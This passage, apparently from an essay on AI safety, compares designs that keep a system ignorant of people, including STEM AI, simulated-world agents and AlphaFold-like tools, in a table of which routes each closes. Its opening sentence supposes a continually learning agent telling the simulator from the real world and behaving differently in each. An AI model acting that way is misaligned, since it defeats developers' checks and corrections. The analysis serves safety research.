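Preventing such awareness would be harder with the agents that Silver and Sutton envisage, because they would continue to learn after release. If developers occasionally returned such an agent to the simulator to check and correct its behaviour, it could learn to tell the simulator from the real world and behave differently in each.

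### Which routes each design closes

The designs differ mainly in how far they separate the system from people after its developers have chosen the training data.

| Design | Training data | Inputs during use | Consequences of actions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM AI | Mostly closed, if developers also remove computer science | Closed only if users stick to abstract problems | Mostly closed if it only answers questions and people don't rate the answers | No help with AI safety or with tasks about people |
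| Agent in a generated world, with automatic rewards | Mostly closed | Closed while it stays there | Open, but with few traces of people | Hard to give it useful tasks |
| Language model without AI research | Partly closed | Open | Open if it uses tools or learns from ratings | Small for most uses, larger for safety research |
| Ineffable's planned agent | Closed to human data | Closed only while it stays in simulation | Wide open | Must learn everything from the beginning, with no proof yet that it can |
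| Silver and Sutton's agents that work with people | Partly closed at most | Open | Wide open | Little loss of usefulness, but little protection |

Developers could try to block all three routes by combining these restrictions. They would train a system on data with no information about people or computers, give it only a narrow kind of input, and never show it what happened to its answers. AlphaFold comes fairly close, since it takes a protein's amino acid sequence, returns a structure, and learns nothing from what biologists do with it. A system can predict protein structures under these restrictions, but one that plans experiments has to see their results, and one that advises a patient has to know something about people.
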